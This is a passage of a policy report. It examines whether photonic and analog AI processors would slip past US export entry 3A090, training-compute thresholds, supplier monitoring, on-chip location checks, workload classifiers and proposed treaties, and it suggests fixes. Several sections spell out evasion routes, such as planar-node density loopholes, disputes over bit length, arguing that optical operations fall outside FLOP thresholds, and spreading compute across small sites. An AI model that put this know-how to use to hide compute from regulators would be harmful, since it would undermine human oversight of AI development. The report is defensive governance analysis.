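If Chinese researchers stopped publishing, outsiders would have to notice alternative hardware by other means, such as export records, reports on training runs, orders to suppliers, satellite images and checks built into chips. Engineers and officials designed nearly all of these around conventional digital chips. A hypothetical photonic cluster in China can serve as a test. To match the 16-bit arithmetic of the 20,000 H100s in Amazon's cluster, it would need about 150,000 processors like Lightmatter's 2025 model. Nobody has built anything close to this, and the example rests on the generous assumption that China has solved the problems of memory, noise and manufacturing. A variant with analog arrays would run finished models rather than train them.

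### What entry 3A090 counts

American export rules list AI chips under entry 3A090. In the wording that BIS published in January 2025, the entry covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units" above set performance limits. The main limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. The entry also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density, roughly TPP per square millimetre, is at least 5.92. A lower tier covers some chips with densities down to 1.6.

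A photonic processor contains digital circuits but multiplies with light. On a narrow reading, only the digital units' arithmetic counts, so the processor scores close to zero. On a broad reading, any chip with a digital unit is covered, and its optical cores count too, because the definition of TPP adds up "all processing units" without repeating the word "digital". A note to the entry supports the broad reading by listing in-memory processors among the covered chips. But the list does not mention photonic processors, and some in-memory processors are fully digital, so the note leaves unclear whether analog ones are covered.

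Suppose the broad reading is right. TPP is 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates (MACs) per second × bit length. A photonic core with PACE's 64 × 64 table, running a billion passes a second on 8-bit numbers, does 64 × 64 × 10⁹, or about 4.1 trillion, MACs a second. Its TPP is 2 × 4.1 × 8, or about 66. A chip would need 74 such cores, or a single table of about 550 × 550, to reach 4,800. Lightmatter's processor does 65.5 trillion MACs a second. Its TPP is about 2,100 if its numbers are counted as 16 bits long, which is above the 1,600 limit, and about 1,050 if they are counted as 8, which is below it.

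### The bit length of an analog device

In a digital chip, the bit length is simply the number of binary digits in each input. In an analog device, an input is a voltage or a beam of light, so somebody has to decide what the equivalent is. A chip that does 300 trillion MACs a second could have any of these scores:

| What one takes as the bit length | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| The number format that the software uses | 16 | 9,600 |
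| The converters that feed in the inputs | 8 | 4,800 |
| The precision implied by a measured signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels | 4.7 | 2,800 |
| The weights that the cells can store | 3 | 1,800 |

The third row calculates B from the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) by rearranging the converter formula to B = (SNR − 1.76)/6.02. BIS's definition doesn't use SNR. It uses the largest bit length among the inputs to the multiplication, which favours the first two rows. That would be a sensible choice for regulators who prefer to overcount, but it would rate a noisy chip with good converters as highly as a precise one, even though a model might run badly on the noisy chip.

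The speed of an analog device is also open to dispute. BIS uses the theoretical peak, which it assumes to be the highest rate the manufacturer advertises. Light crosses an optical core in about 0.2 nanoseconds, so a manufacturer could advertise five billion passes a second for a core whose electronics can handle only one billion. Processors that a laboratory builds for its own use have no advertised rate.

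The TPP of ACCEL, the Tsinghua image chip, depends heavily on which operations are counted. Its makers gave two figures for its speed, 4,550 trillion and 301 trillion operations a second. With 8-bit numbers, and counting operations as a datasheet would, these come to TPPs of about 36,000 and 2,400. The higher TPP is more than twice that of an H100, although ACCEL's task was to sort pictures into three categories. But most of those operations happen in etched glass plates, and BIS counts processing units on the integrated circuit. Excluding the plates leaves only the grid of light detectors, which has a TPP below 1.

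Neuromorphic chips raise a similar problem. TPP counts multiply-accumulates, but these chips often add without multiplying, so whether their additions count toward the total depends on how one reads the rule.

### Density, nodes and transistor counts

BIS uses performance density to catch small but efficient chips, because a buyer could combine several to replace one large chip. The measure divides TPP by the area of the logic chips made with non-planar transistors. In a planar transistor, the channel lies flat under the gate. Non-planar designs raise the channel into a fin or wrap the gate completely around it to improve the gate's control. Chipmakers generally adopted them at around 16 or 14 nanometres.

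A chip made entirely with planar transistors therefore has an applicable area of zero, so its density is undefined. The natural reading is that the density limits don't apply to it, which leaves only the TPP limit of 4,800. A 7-nanometre digital chip with a TPP of 4,000 and a 600-square-millimetre die has a density of 6.7, so it falls under the entry. A photonic processor with the same TPP and 28-nanometre planar electronics would fall outside it.

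The formula can also exclude processors that mix the two. Lightmatter's control chips use a 12-nanometre process with non-planar transistors, so their area counts. With a TPP of about 2,100, the processor would enter the lower tier if that area were below about 655 square millimetres. Fitting the package's 50 billion transistors into that area would require a density of 76 million per square millimetre, about twice what a 12-nanometre process allows. By this estimate, the processor falls outside 3A090 even on the broad reading.

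The exemption for planar chips makes sense for digital hardware, since planar chips can't do much arithmetic for their size and power. It makes less sense for devices whose multipliers don't depend on small transistors. Analog arrays have run at 40, 65 and 180 nanometres. The IBM and Micron flash chip used a 14-nanometre logic chip, which counts as advanced, but its memory had 48 layers, and BIS's definition of an advanced flash chip starts at 128.

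Contract chipmakers face a stricter test. Since January 2025 they have had to presume that a logic chip is a restricted AI chip if it uses a process of 16/14 nanometres or below or has non-planar transistors. An approved or authorised designer can rebut the presumption with a statement of the chip's performance. Otherwise, the factory or a vetted packaging company has to confirm that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

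BIS chose node and transistor count because a factory can check them. The factory knows which process it used, and it can multiply the chip's area by the density of that process to get an upper estimate of the number of transistors. BIS wrote that designers could previously misdescribe a chip's performance in ways the factory had trouble detecting.

A Chinese company that copied Lightmatter's design and took it to TSMC would probably fail this test because of the 50 billion transistors in the control chips, even though the processor's TPP and density would be below every performance limit. If the company used 28-nanometre electronics, as PACE does, the presumption would not arise. The test detects advanced electronics, so it catches a photonic processor only if the processor uses them.

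### What changed in 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the rules around 3A090 several times in 2026, but the changes it announced were about buyers, destinations and paperwork. In January it opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and kept the existing definition of TPP (BIS, 2026). An analog chip that keeps its weights in its cells would easily stay under the bandwidth limit, since it needs to fetch little from memory.

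In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved one date in the foundry presumption to the end of the year. Guidance in May addressed which companies count as Chinese buyers, according to Quartz (2026).

The November rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It leaves designers in restricted countries fewer ways to rebut the foundry presumption, requires licences for more destinations and controls the renting of chips to Chinese companies. Neither the bureau's summary nor the list of changes in Morrison Foerster's briefing includes new wording for "digital processing units", bit length or performance density.

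The rental control applies above 12 million TPP, the equivalent of 2,500 chips rated at 4,800 each. Operators can't avoid it by splitting a cluster across sites, because it counts data centres that share resources over a network as one. The control was a considerable change of position for BIS, which had concluded in 2009 and 2014 that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity remotely, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

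On the broad reading, the hypothetical photonic cluster has about 314 million TPP, 26 times the limit. But exporters need the licence only for items in 3A090 and a few related entries. If the processors fall outside those entries, a company could put all 150,000 of them in a Malaysian data centre and rent them to Chinese customers without triggering this control. A cluster with one 64 × 64 core per chip would need more than 180,000 chips to reach the limit.

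### Training thresholds

Laws on AI developers use a different measure, the number of operations in a training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A calculation done by passing current through a resistor uses neither of these formats, which both represent numbers in binary digits.

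A developer could argue that the analog or optical multiplications in a run are not operations of either kind. The imaginary cluster could do 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days at peak speed. If 95% of them were multiplications by tables of weights, all done optically, the digital circuits would do only 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the European threshold. A regulator would probably reject this argument, because the threshold is meant to find capable models, and could count each optical multiply-accumulate as two operations. Precision would still complicate the count, because an operation on 4-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers, and analog hardware might need more or longer runs to make up for its noise.

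This problem is smaller than it appears. Analog arrays are poorly suited to training, so a developer would most likely train on digital chips, where counting works, and copy the finished model to analog ones. The threshold would miss how many copies of the model the developer could then run, but it already misses that for GPUs because it doesn't measure deployment.

The figures also come from the developers themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that neither the EU nor the United States can independently check reported training compute by technical means. A company that wants to sell its model in Europe has a reason to report honestly, but a Chinese military laboratory would not report at all. The American executive order of 2023 asked for reports on clusters with fast networking and more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The photonic cluster and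 Amazon's, at 2 × 10¹⁹, would both have fallen below that threshold.

### What suppliers would notice

The supply chain for conventional AI chips is easy to monitor because a few companies control its hardest steps. How well the same monitoring would work for an alternative processor depends on the parts it needs.

- Advanced nodes. A design with 12-nanometre electronics needs TSMC, Samsung, Intel or one of China's few advanced factories. Foreign factories have to send BIS quarterly reports on certain customers, with product names and quantities, but SMIC's order book is closed to foreigners.
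- HBM. Photonic processors need fast memory as much as GPUs do. An H100 has five stacks, which suggests around 100,000 for the whole cluster. That is only about 1% of the foreign stacks that Chinese companies stockpiled before December 2024. Analog arrays that hold the whole model might need none.
- Lasers. Lightmatter's processor uses 1.6 watts of light, so the cluster would need about 240 kilowatts. If each laser supplied 100 milliwatts, that would be 2.4 million lasers.
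- Converters. Radar and radio equipment also use fast converters between analog and digital signals, and a designer can build them into the processor's own chips, in which case no converter supplier would receive an order.
- Optical chips. At about 40 cores to a six-inch wafer, the cluster would need 15,000 wafers, or 15 months' full output from CHIPX's lithium niobate line.

An order for millions of lasers from a single buyer would be large enough to notice. But lasers are also used in fibre-optic networks and in the optical links that Huawei is building into its AI systems. Lightelligence earns most of its revenue from such links, so monitors would learn little from its orders for lasers or modulators about whether it was building processors. Iraq's purchases of iron and copper were also hard to interpret because the metals had other uses.

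The export rules on tools also provide little warning. They cover the older lithography machines that use deep-ultraviolet light only if the machines can print features of 45 nanometres or less, while the optical parts on a photonic chip are hundreds of nanometres across. A company that bought tools only for those parts would not need the machines that BIS watches most closely.

Analysts can also look for suspicious flows in customs records. Ansari describes a method that compares what countries report shipping to one another to find intermediaries that route controlled chips to forbidden buyers. The method would be much less useful for this hardware, because one of the customs codes it relies on covers all integrated circuits, and a Chinese processor made from Chinese parts would cross no border.

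### Buildings and electricity

Analysts would have a much better chance of finding the site. Lightmatter's processor draws about 80 watts, including the light, so 150,000 of them would use about 12 megawatts. The 20,000 H100s they replace use 14 megawatts at full power. Memory, servers, networks and cooling would add to both. The cluster would also contain more than seven times as many packages, so it would probably need more floor space.

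Future hardware might use less power. If the analog estimate by Chen and colleagues held for a whole language model, energy use would fall by a factor of 2.5, and Amazon's 25 megawatts would become 10. That still requires a substation and a lot of cooling. A site using less than one megawatt might pass for an ordinary factory, but the hardware would have to be 25 times more efficient overall. Even if multiplication used no energy, this would be possible only if it takes at least 96% of the energy in a conventional system, and Lightmatter puts the share at half or less.

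Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes that a developer can't hide a frontier-scale data centre from satellites and power-grid monitoring. On present figures, photonic and analog hardware does not change that.

Such hardware would change what analysts conclude from the power they observe. To convert megawatts into computing power, they have to assume which chips are inside, because the roof and cooling towers don't show this. Cottier and Bye's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site, 81,000 H100-equivalents, rests on such an assumption. If the buildings held processors 2.5 times more efficient than assumed, the true figure would be about 200,000, well above the top of their 90% interval. If they held an inefficient prototype, the estimate would be too high.

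Heat and power use don't show what a computer is doing, either. Climate models and molecular simulations keep big machines busy for weeks, as AI training does. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready to use for finding large computing sites but notes that nobody has published its false-alarm rate for detecting AI training. American analysts had similar trouble working out what the Tarmiya site in Iraq was for.

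### Location checks and workload monitoring

Ansari grades 20 proposed mechanisms for governing AI through hardware, from those already in use to speculative ones. Many of the mechanisms that would give the most detail rely on features of Nvidia GPUs.

In a location check, for example, a trusted server sends a chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds must come from a chip within 1,500 kilometres, and using several servers can narrow down the location. Setting up and running a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, by one estimate. The H100 can take part because Nvidia builds a key and a protected processing area into it at the factory. A photonic processor could carry the same circuits in its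 electronic control chip, but its Chinese maker would have to install them and let a foreign server communicate with the chip, which it has no reason to do.

On-chip operation counting depends more on the hardware. An H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. An optical core performs 16,384 multiply-accumulates in one pass through a 128 × 128 table without executing any arithmetic instructions, so such counters would record little besides the electronic steps between passes.

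Another proposal would spread thousands of tiny off-switches across the chip, each blocking some of the chip's logic unless the switch regularly receives a signed permit. Each switch takes almost 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. Photonic processors with large control chips have room for them. WUJI, with 5,931 transistors, could not hold even one. This matters little at WUJI's present speed, but it shows that the design assumes a chip with far more transistors.

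Cloud providers can also infer what customers are doing from how the machines behave. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using power draw, network traffic, processor activity and memory traffic. Another signal is the share of instructions that are multiply-accumulate operations. These patterns could look different on analog hardware. An analog array that holds its weights causes little memory traffic, and its multiplications do not appear among the instructions. Researchers would need recordings from analog machines to train a new classifier, and hardly any such machines exist. Even on GPUs, nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

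Monitoring methods that focus on people and buildings would work without changes. A cloud provider can check a customer's identity and keep billing records whatever the hardware. An inspector who enters a hall can see unfamiliar racks, take a processor away for testing and question the operators. Ansari rates physical inspection as already feasible, although it is labour-intensive and can't be continuous. As in Iraq, inspectors first need the right to enter.

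### What licences show about China's own chips

How much the flaws in 3A090 matter depends on whether the goal is denial or visibility. For denial, they matter if a foreign company makes an alternative processor that China wants and cannot make itself. Such a processor might fall outside the entry, and its maker could then sell it without a licence unless some other control applied. In late 2026 this risk is small, because the best-known foreign alternative, Lightmatter's processor, does an eighth as much arithmetic as a 2022 GPU, and the company has focused commercially on optical links. The risk would grow quickly if an American or European firm started selling a competitive photonic or analog accelerator.

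The flaws affect visibility much less, because 3A090 produces records only of what exporters ask to sell, not a count of China's chips. The United States also claims authority over many chips made abroad with American tools, but a Chinese factory has little reason to apply to Washington before delivering to a Chinese customer. After the rules of late 2024, Lightelligence moved its later projects to Chinese factories and foreign chipmakers stopped receiving its new designs, which even perfect wording in 3A090 would not reverse.

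The way computing power is defined affects what monitors see only where someone has agreed to have their chips counted. A register of AI chips, or an international treaty that limits clusters by size, would need a unit, and the obvious candidates are TPP and H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent compares peak speeds on 8-bit numbers, so the dispute over bit length applies to it too. Two honest inspectors reading the same photonic processor's specifications could reach figures that differ by a factor of two or more.

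### Larger gaps that already exist

Monitors face the same difficulties with hardware already in use. The table compares three ways a Chinese developer's computing power could escape notice.

| Source of information | Huawei chips in a Chinese data centre | Smuggled or bought GPUs at many small sites | Photonic or analog cluster in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export records | None for chips made in China | Record of the first sale only | None |
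| Performance per chip | Known fairly well | Known | Open to dispute |
| Buildings and power | Visible | Hard to see | Visible, but capacity uncertain |
| Checks built into chips | Only if Huawei adds them | Possible on recent Nvidia chips | Only if the maker adds them |

Domestic digital chips are a far larger blind spot in quantity than the CHIPX line. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, and outsiders have to infer it from memory supplies, teardowns and company statements. The CHIPX line could add perhaps 16,000 H100-equivalents a year if it made only perfect computing cores. The uncertainty about smuggling is also far larger than that, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggled chips is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, some 80 times the line's possible annual output.

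Monitors of alternative hardware would depend most on searching for big buildings, and distributed training weakens that method. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results constantly, so they must sit close together. Newer algorithms let groups of chips work separately for a while and then exchange compressed summaries, which an ordinary internet connection can carry. A developer could spread a training run over sites that each look too small to notice.

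Rahman modelled distributed training across sites of no more than 16 H100-equivalents each, the limit in one proposed treaty. He estimates that about $31 million of hardware could complete a run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations within two years. The method loses efficiency as sites are added, and a run of 10²⁶ would take about $3.8 billion of hardware but only match a well-designed run of about 2 × 10²⁵ in a single data centre. These figures extrapolate beyond the experiments behind them, and the frontier has moved well past that scale. Still, the hardware is on sale today and runs standard software, so distributed training is a more immediate problem for monitors than photonic processors are.

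The two problems could combine. At the per-chip power draw of Amazon's cluster, 16 H100s use about 20 kilowatts. With hardware that needed 2.5 times less energy to run a model, a site drawing the same power could do the work of 40 H100s. Analog chips suit such sites better than GPUs do in one respect, because serving a finished model to users, unlike training it, needs little communication between sites. A country that trained its models in a few large, well-known data centres could run them on efficient hardware in hundreds of small ones, and satellite analysts would count only the large ones.

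## How the rules could cover such hardware, and at what cost

The smallest fix would be to change a few words in entry 3A090. BIS could delete "digital" from "digital processing units" and set the bit length of an analog or optical multiplier at the resolution of its input converters. It could also count the area of optical and analog arrays when it calculates performance density, so that the density limits cover planar electronics too. The new wording would restrict almost no current hardware. Lightmatter's processor, for example, would have a TPP of at most about 2,100 and a density of at most 1.5, just under the lowest density limit of 1.6. But the change would have few downsides, and manufacturers would know years ahead how BIS intended to treat better versions.

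### Measuring finished work

A benchmark would avoid the dispute over what counts as an operation. A regulator would choose a reference language model, set a minimum score on a test, and record how many tokens per second the whole processor produces, including its memory and electronics. Dividing that rate by an H100's would express it in H100-equivalents. A chip too noisy to reach the minimum score would be rated zero, as would ACCEL, which cannot run a language model.

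*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) proposes that makers of low-power AI chips publish the energy each chip uses per answer on a standard task. The proposal builds on NeuroBench, a shared set of tests for neuromorphic chips that records accuracy, delay and energy.

The main example is IBM's NorthPole, which produced 42 tokens per joule with a language model of 3 billion weights, about 73 times as many as an H100. The test conditions favored NorthPole, because its system handled 28 requests at once and used numbers with fewer bits, while the H100 answered one request at a time. An H100 produces far more tokens per joule when it serves many users together. NorthPole is also a digital chip whose multiply-accumulates BIS can already count, so it is weak evidence that operation counts miss unusual hardware.

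Still, satellite analysts who don't know which processors a building holds can't tell how many tokens it generates per joule. Processors drawing 5 megawatts would generate 2.9 million tokens a second at the H100's efficiency and 210 million at NorthPole's.

GAO warned in 2000 that designers would optimise their machines for any standard benchmark. A regulator could reduce this by changing the reference model every year and keeping part of the test secret. The January 2026 rule already provides for testing laboratories, because exporters of H200-class chips to China must have samples tested. BIS requires the laboratory to have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale, and expects only about 100 extra licence applications a year. But the rule doesn't reach chips that China makes for itself, because no exporter is involved. To test one of those, outsiders would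 have to buy it, as they did with Huawei's Ascend, or persuade China to submit it.

### Declaring large computing sites

The most detailed plan for declaring sites comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that expects artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to cause human extinction if companies build it soon. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the plan works mainly through hardware because software is much harder to monitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text. Within 120 days, each country would declare every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, with its location, chip types, quantities and serial numbers. Countries would update these declarations every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

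The definitions leave a gap for alternative hardware. Scher and colleagues treat AI chips as a subset of "advanced computer chips", which they define as circuits made on processes "at least as advanced as the 28 nanometer process node". An analog array made at 40, 65 or 180 nanometres would therefore not count as an AI chip, however fast it was. In their commentary on the text, though, they would monitor anything above the size limit that can train or run AI.

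*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft treaty, defines "advanced hardware" as chips "that can be used to build artificial intelligence systems above the Danger Threshold", which covers chips that work on any physical principle. But inspectors would have to judge what a chip could be used to build, and the definition might not cover processors that only run finished models.

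Governments could avoid having to define chips by setting the limit in megawatts. Suppose every computing site above 1 megawatt had to register. A site at that limit could run about 800 H100s at the power draw of Amazon's cluster, or the equivalent of 2,000 if the processors were 2.5 times more efficient. Both are small next to a frontier cluster. But banks, weather services, bitcoin miners and ordinary cloud companies would have to register too. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. A 1-megawatt limit would therefore be near the edge of what other countries could check.

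Under the rules Scher and colleagues propose, once inspectors are inside, an owner must switch off any machine if no method gives enough assurance about what it is doing. The owner of an unfamiliar processor would therefore have to make it inspectable before using it. One proposed method is to run a declared job again and check whether the results match. This would need some tolerance for analog chips, which give slightly different answers each time.

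All this requires China's consent, and MIRI's draft would let China withhold it case by case. Inspecting a suspected site would require a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's own council votes against it. The draft partly compensates by having both countries continue their own intelligence work, and each would learn from the other's refusal where to look.

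### Watching the inputs

Scher and colleagues would have inspectors follow AI chips from the production of memory and processors through packaging, testing and assembly, and would halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot monitor. Memory and advanced packaging are also the best inputs to monitor in the case of photonic processors, because optical cores must keep reloading weights and few companies make the fastest memory, known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Lasers, modulators and converters have so many other uses that requiring licences for them would burden the fibre-optic industry and reveal little. Governments could instead require reports of unusual orders, such as half a million lasers for a buyer that does not build networks. These measures would not work well for analog arrays, which may not need HBM.

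Denying rivals inputs also makes it harder to monitor the inputs they use. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, writes that the American controls forced companies to withdraw staff from Chinese chip factories, and that the industry now knows much less about what happens there. Engineers who service the machines would be among the first foreigners to notice a production line switching to photonic processors.

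### Changing the rules in time

The nuclear suppliers left a known gap open for more than a decade, so updating the rules quickly matters as much as wording them well. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could immediately change training thresholds, cluster sizes and research limits if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Triolo proposes a slower American version, with a standing panel of industry experts and regular reviews of the thresholds. Companies on the panel would sell the chips it reviewed, so it would also need independent engineers.

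Officials with fast powers also need to know when to use them. The table gives some possible triggers, with illustrative figures.

| Sign | Where outsiders might see it | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A photonic or analog processor runs a model with 100 billion weights at nearly digital accuracy | Papers, product launches | Benchmark such chips and apply the limits to them |
| A factory can make 100,000 H100-equivalents of them a year | Tool orders, local government plans | Require reports on lasers, memory and packaging |
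| A company buys more HBM than its known chips could use | Supplier records, teardowns | Request an inspection and revise estimates of computing power |
| Leading research groups suddenly stop publishing | Databases of papers | Direct more intelligence work at them |

The factory in the second row would make about a ninth as much computing power as Huawei's 2026 output, which is enough to matter but leaves time to act. Research groups may stop publishing for ordinary reasons, such as a lost grant, so regulators should not change a rule only because a group has stopped.

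### Rules for models and companies

A rule based on what a model can do would not need to define a chip. Scher and colleagues would prefer such a rule, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. By the time a test finds a dangerous ability, the model already exists and someone can copy it.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposes regulating companies rather than individual models. He argues that thresholds for models quickly become outdated, and that several failed to cover the reasoning models developers made by extensively training existing models further. Rules for a company could cover its security practices and all its models, including those it uses only internally. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the think tank Chatham House,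 recommends combining training thresholds, limits on who may query powerful models and how much, and identity checks on cloud customers.

These rules would work the same way for a model on photonic hardware. But like today's training thresholds, they would not cover a Chinese military laboratory that ran its own model on its own processors.

### Restricting hardware research

MIRI's draft would also restrict the research that leads to new hardware. Article VIII applies to work that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification". Its list of such work includes "Advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components" and "Design of more performant or more efficient AI chips". A technical division would class each activity as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled work, and countries could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work.

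The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version of the text, *Article VIII*, which has the same two hardware clauses and adds "Research into computer artificial intelligence paradigms beyond machine learning". The 2025 paper exempts research on specific applications, such as materials science, but the website's article does not.

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for restricting hardware research. A more efficient chip uses less electricity, so its owner can hide a data centre more easily, and monitoring production is feasible only because few companies can make advanced chips. Both reasons apply strongly to a successful photonic or analog processor, but the draft's wording fits such hardware less well. A 40-nanometre analog array is not an "AI chip" under the draft's definition, though it might count as "AI-relevant". Growing better sheets of molybdenum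 disulfide could pass as materials science until someone makes an AI processor from them, and by then most of the difficult work would be done.

Rules on such hardware would be harder to enforce than rules on conventional chips. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring chip companies, because a small group could hardly build an advanced factory in secret. But university groups can develop photonic and analog chips using older factories, as Tsinghua's team did with a 180-nanometre process.

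The proposal would also reach far into ordinary science, and Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They argue that AI improves through better algorithms as well as more computing power, so it could keep improving if only the scale of training were limited. Readers who doubt that superintelligence is close or that it would be so dangerous will think the restrictions go too far. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a MIRI research agenda, lists some 400 open questions, including whether compute governance is viable and what other means governments would have of controlling AI.

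### Whether controls spur a rival

Ball thinks the American export controls worked reasonably well but appear to have made China redouble its investment in chips. He expects controls built into the chips to "only add to the incentive" to develop an alternative. Once a rival has an alternative, he argues, compute governance no longer works as a tool of foreign policy. A buyer that suspects a foreign government can track its chips or switch them off has a reason to pay more for domestic chips, even when it can legally import foreign ones. Ball also regards built-in controls as a security weakness that hackers could exploit.

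The timing strengthens his argument. Ansari reports an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A rival would hear of the plan at the start and could begin developing its own chips immediately, while monitors would wait five and a half to eight years for most of the benefit. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that retrofitting chips that governments already track could cut the four-year rollout to one or two years, but the controls would still have to be developed first.

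A buyer who can get a chip with a location check has less reason to build its own than a buyer who can get nothing. On-chip controls therefore strengthen a rival's incentive to build its own chips if a government adds them to chips the rival could already buy, and weaken it if the government uses them in place of a ban. There is little experience to test Ball's prediction against, because no American law yet requires location checks. If he is right, China will mostly build more chips like the Ascend, which are easier for monitors to count than photonic processors.

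An international agreement could give its members less reason to develop substitute hardware, though countries left out would have more. Scher and colleagues propose approving sales of AI chips between members by default and refusing sales to other countries by default. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes a similar bargain, with technical support for signatories and export controls on everyone else.

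### Selling chips below the frontier

Washington could also reduce the incentive without a treaty by letting companies sell China chips somewhat worse than the best. Triolo, a partner at an advisory firm that works on China, describes three policies: ban all exports, keep fixed thresholds, or adopt a sliding scale that rises as the frontier moves. He suggests treating only Nvidia's newest generations as advanced and moving the line for advanced manufacturing from 16/14 nanometres to 3 or 2. Supporters of such sales, including Jensen Huang and the White House adviser David Sacks, say the sales fund American research, keep Chinese developers on American software and show what those developers are doing.

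Opponents reply that the chips add to China's computing power at once, while the benefit depends on preventing something that may never happen. A million H200s would increase ChinaTalk's estimate of China's stock by more than a third. Suppose selling them lowered the chance of a competitive Chinese photonic processor from 5% to 4%. The sale would be justified on that ground only if the processor would do more than 100 times as much harm as the extra chips. If the sale also lowered the chance that Huawei catches up from 60% to 50%, that outcome would need to be only more than 10 times as harmful as the extra chips. The percentages are invented, but they show that the case for selling chips to prevent near substitutes is much stronger than the case for selling them to prevent photonics.

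Washington could also refuse sales now and loosen its rules if warning signs appeared, since photonic processors are years from competing with GPUs. Loosening the rules then would be too late to undo the growth of Chinese digital chips, because China would keep the skills it had gained.

Beijing may prevent the policy from working. Triolo thinks it probably told companies not to buy the H20 after American officials spoke of making Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. By late February 2026, Washington had approved no H200 exports under the January rule, and Triolo doubted that Beijing would let companies meet conditions such as revealing their customers. If few chips are sold, the sales won't add much to China's computing power or weaken its push for self-reliance.

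### Costs for science, industry and allies

Broad rules would hurt small makers most. Kashif and colleagues note that neuromorphic chips have high engineering costs and small production runs, and that each country's certification requirement adds to those costs. A $1 million test adds $1 to each chip in a run of a million, but $1,000 to each chip in a run of a thousand. A rule meant to cover only hardware that matters for frontier AI could exempt small runs at little risk.

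Most photonics sales are of products that don't worry monitors. Lightelligence earns most of its revenue from optical links, which American data centres also need. Controls on modulators or lasers would reduce the sales that Western suppliers use to fund research. Triolo cites a New York Fed study from April 2024, which found that export controls imposed significant costs on the American companies whose technology they were supposed to protect. China can also retaliate, as it did in April 2025 by requiring licences to export seven rare earths.

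New rules also take officials' time away from enforcing existing ones. In 2025, Ball described BIS as underfunded and dependent on outdated computer systems. Officials who check licences for laser parts have less time to investigate smuggled GPUs, which are a far larger source of computing power.

Allies would also have to agree. Chatham House says that partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan need a steady American position to follow. Instead they saw the United States introduce and withdraw the Diffusion Rule, then approve H200 sales with a 25% tariff while Congress pushed for tighter controls. If the United States restricted photonic parts without its allies, Chinese buyers could turn to the new photonic production lines in Europe.
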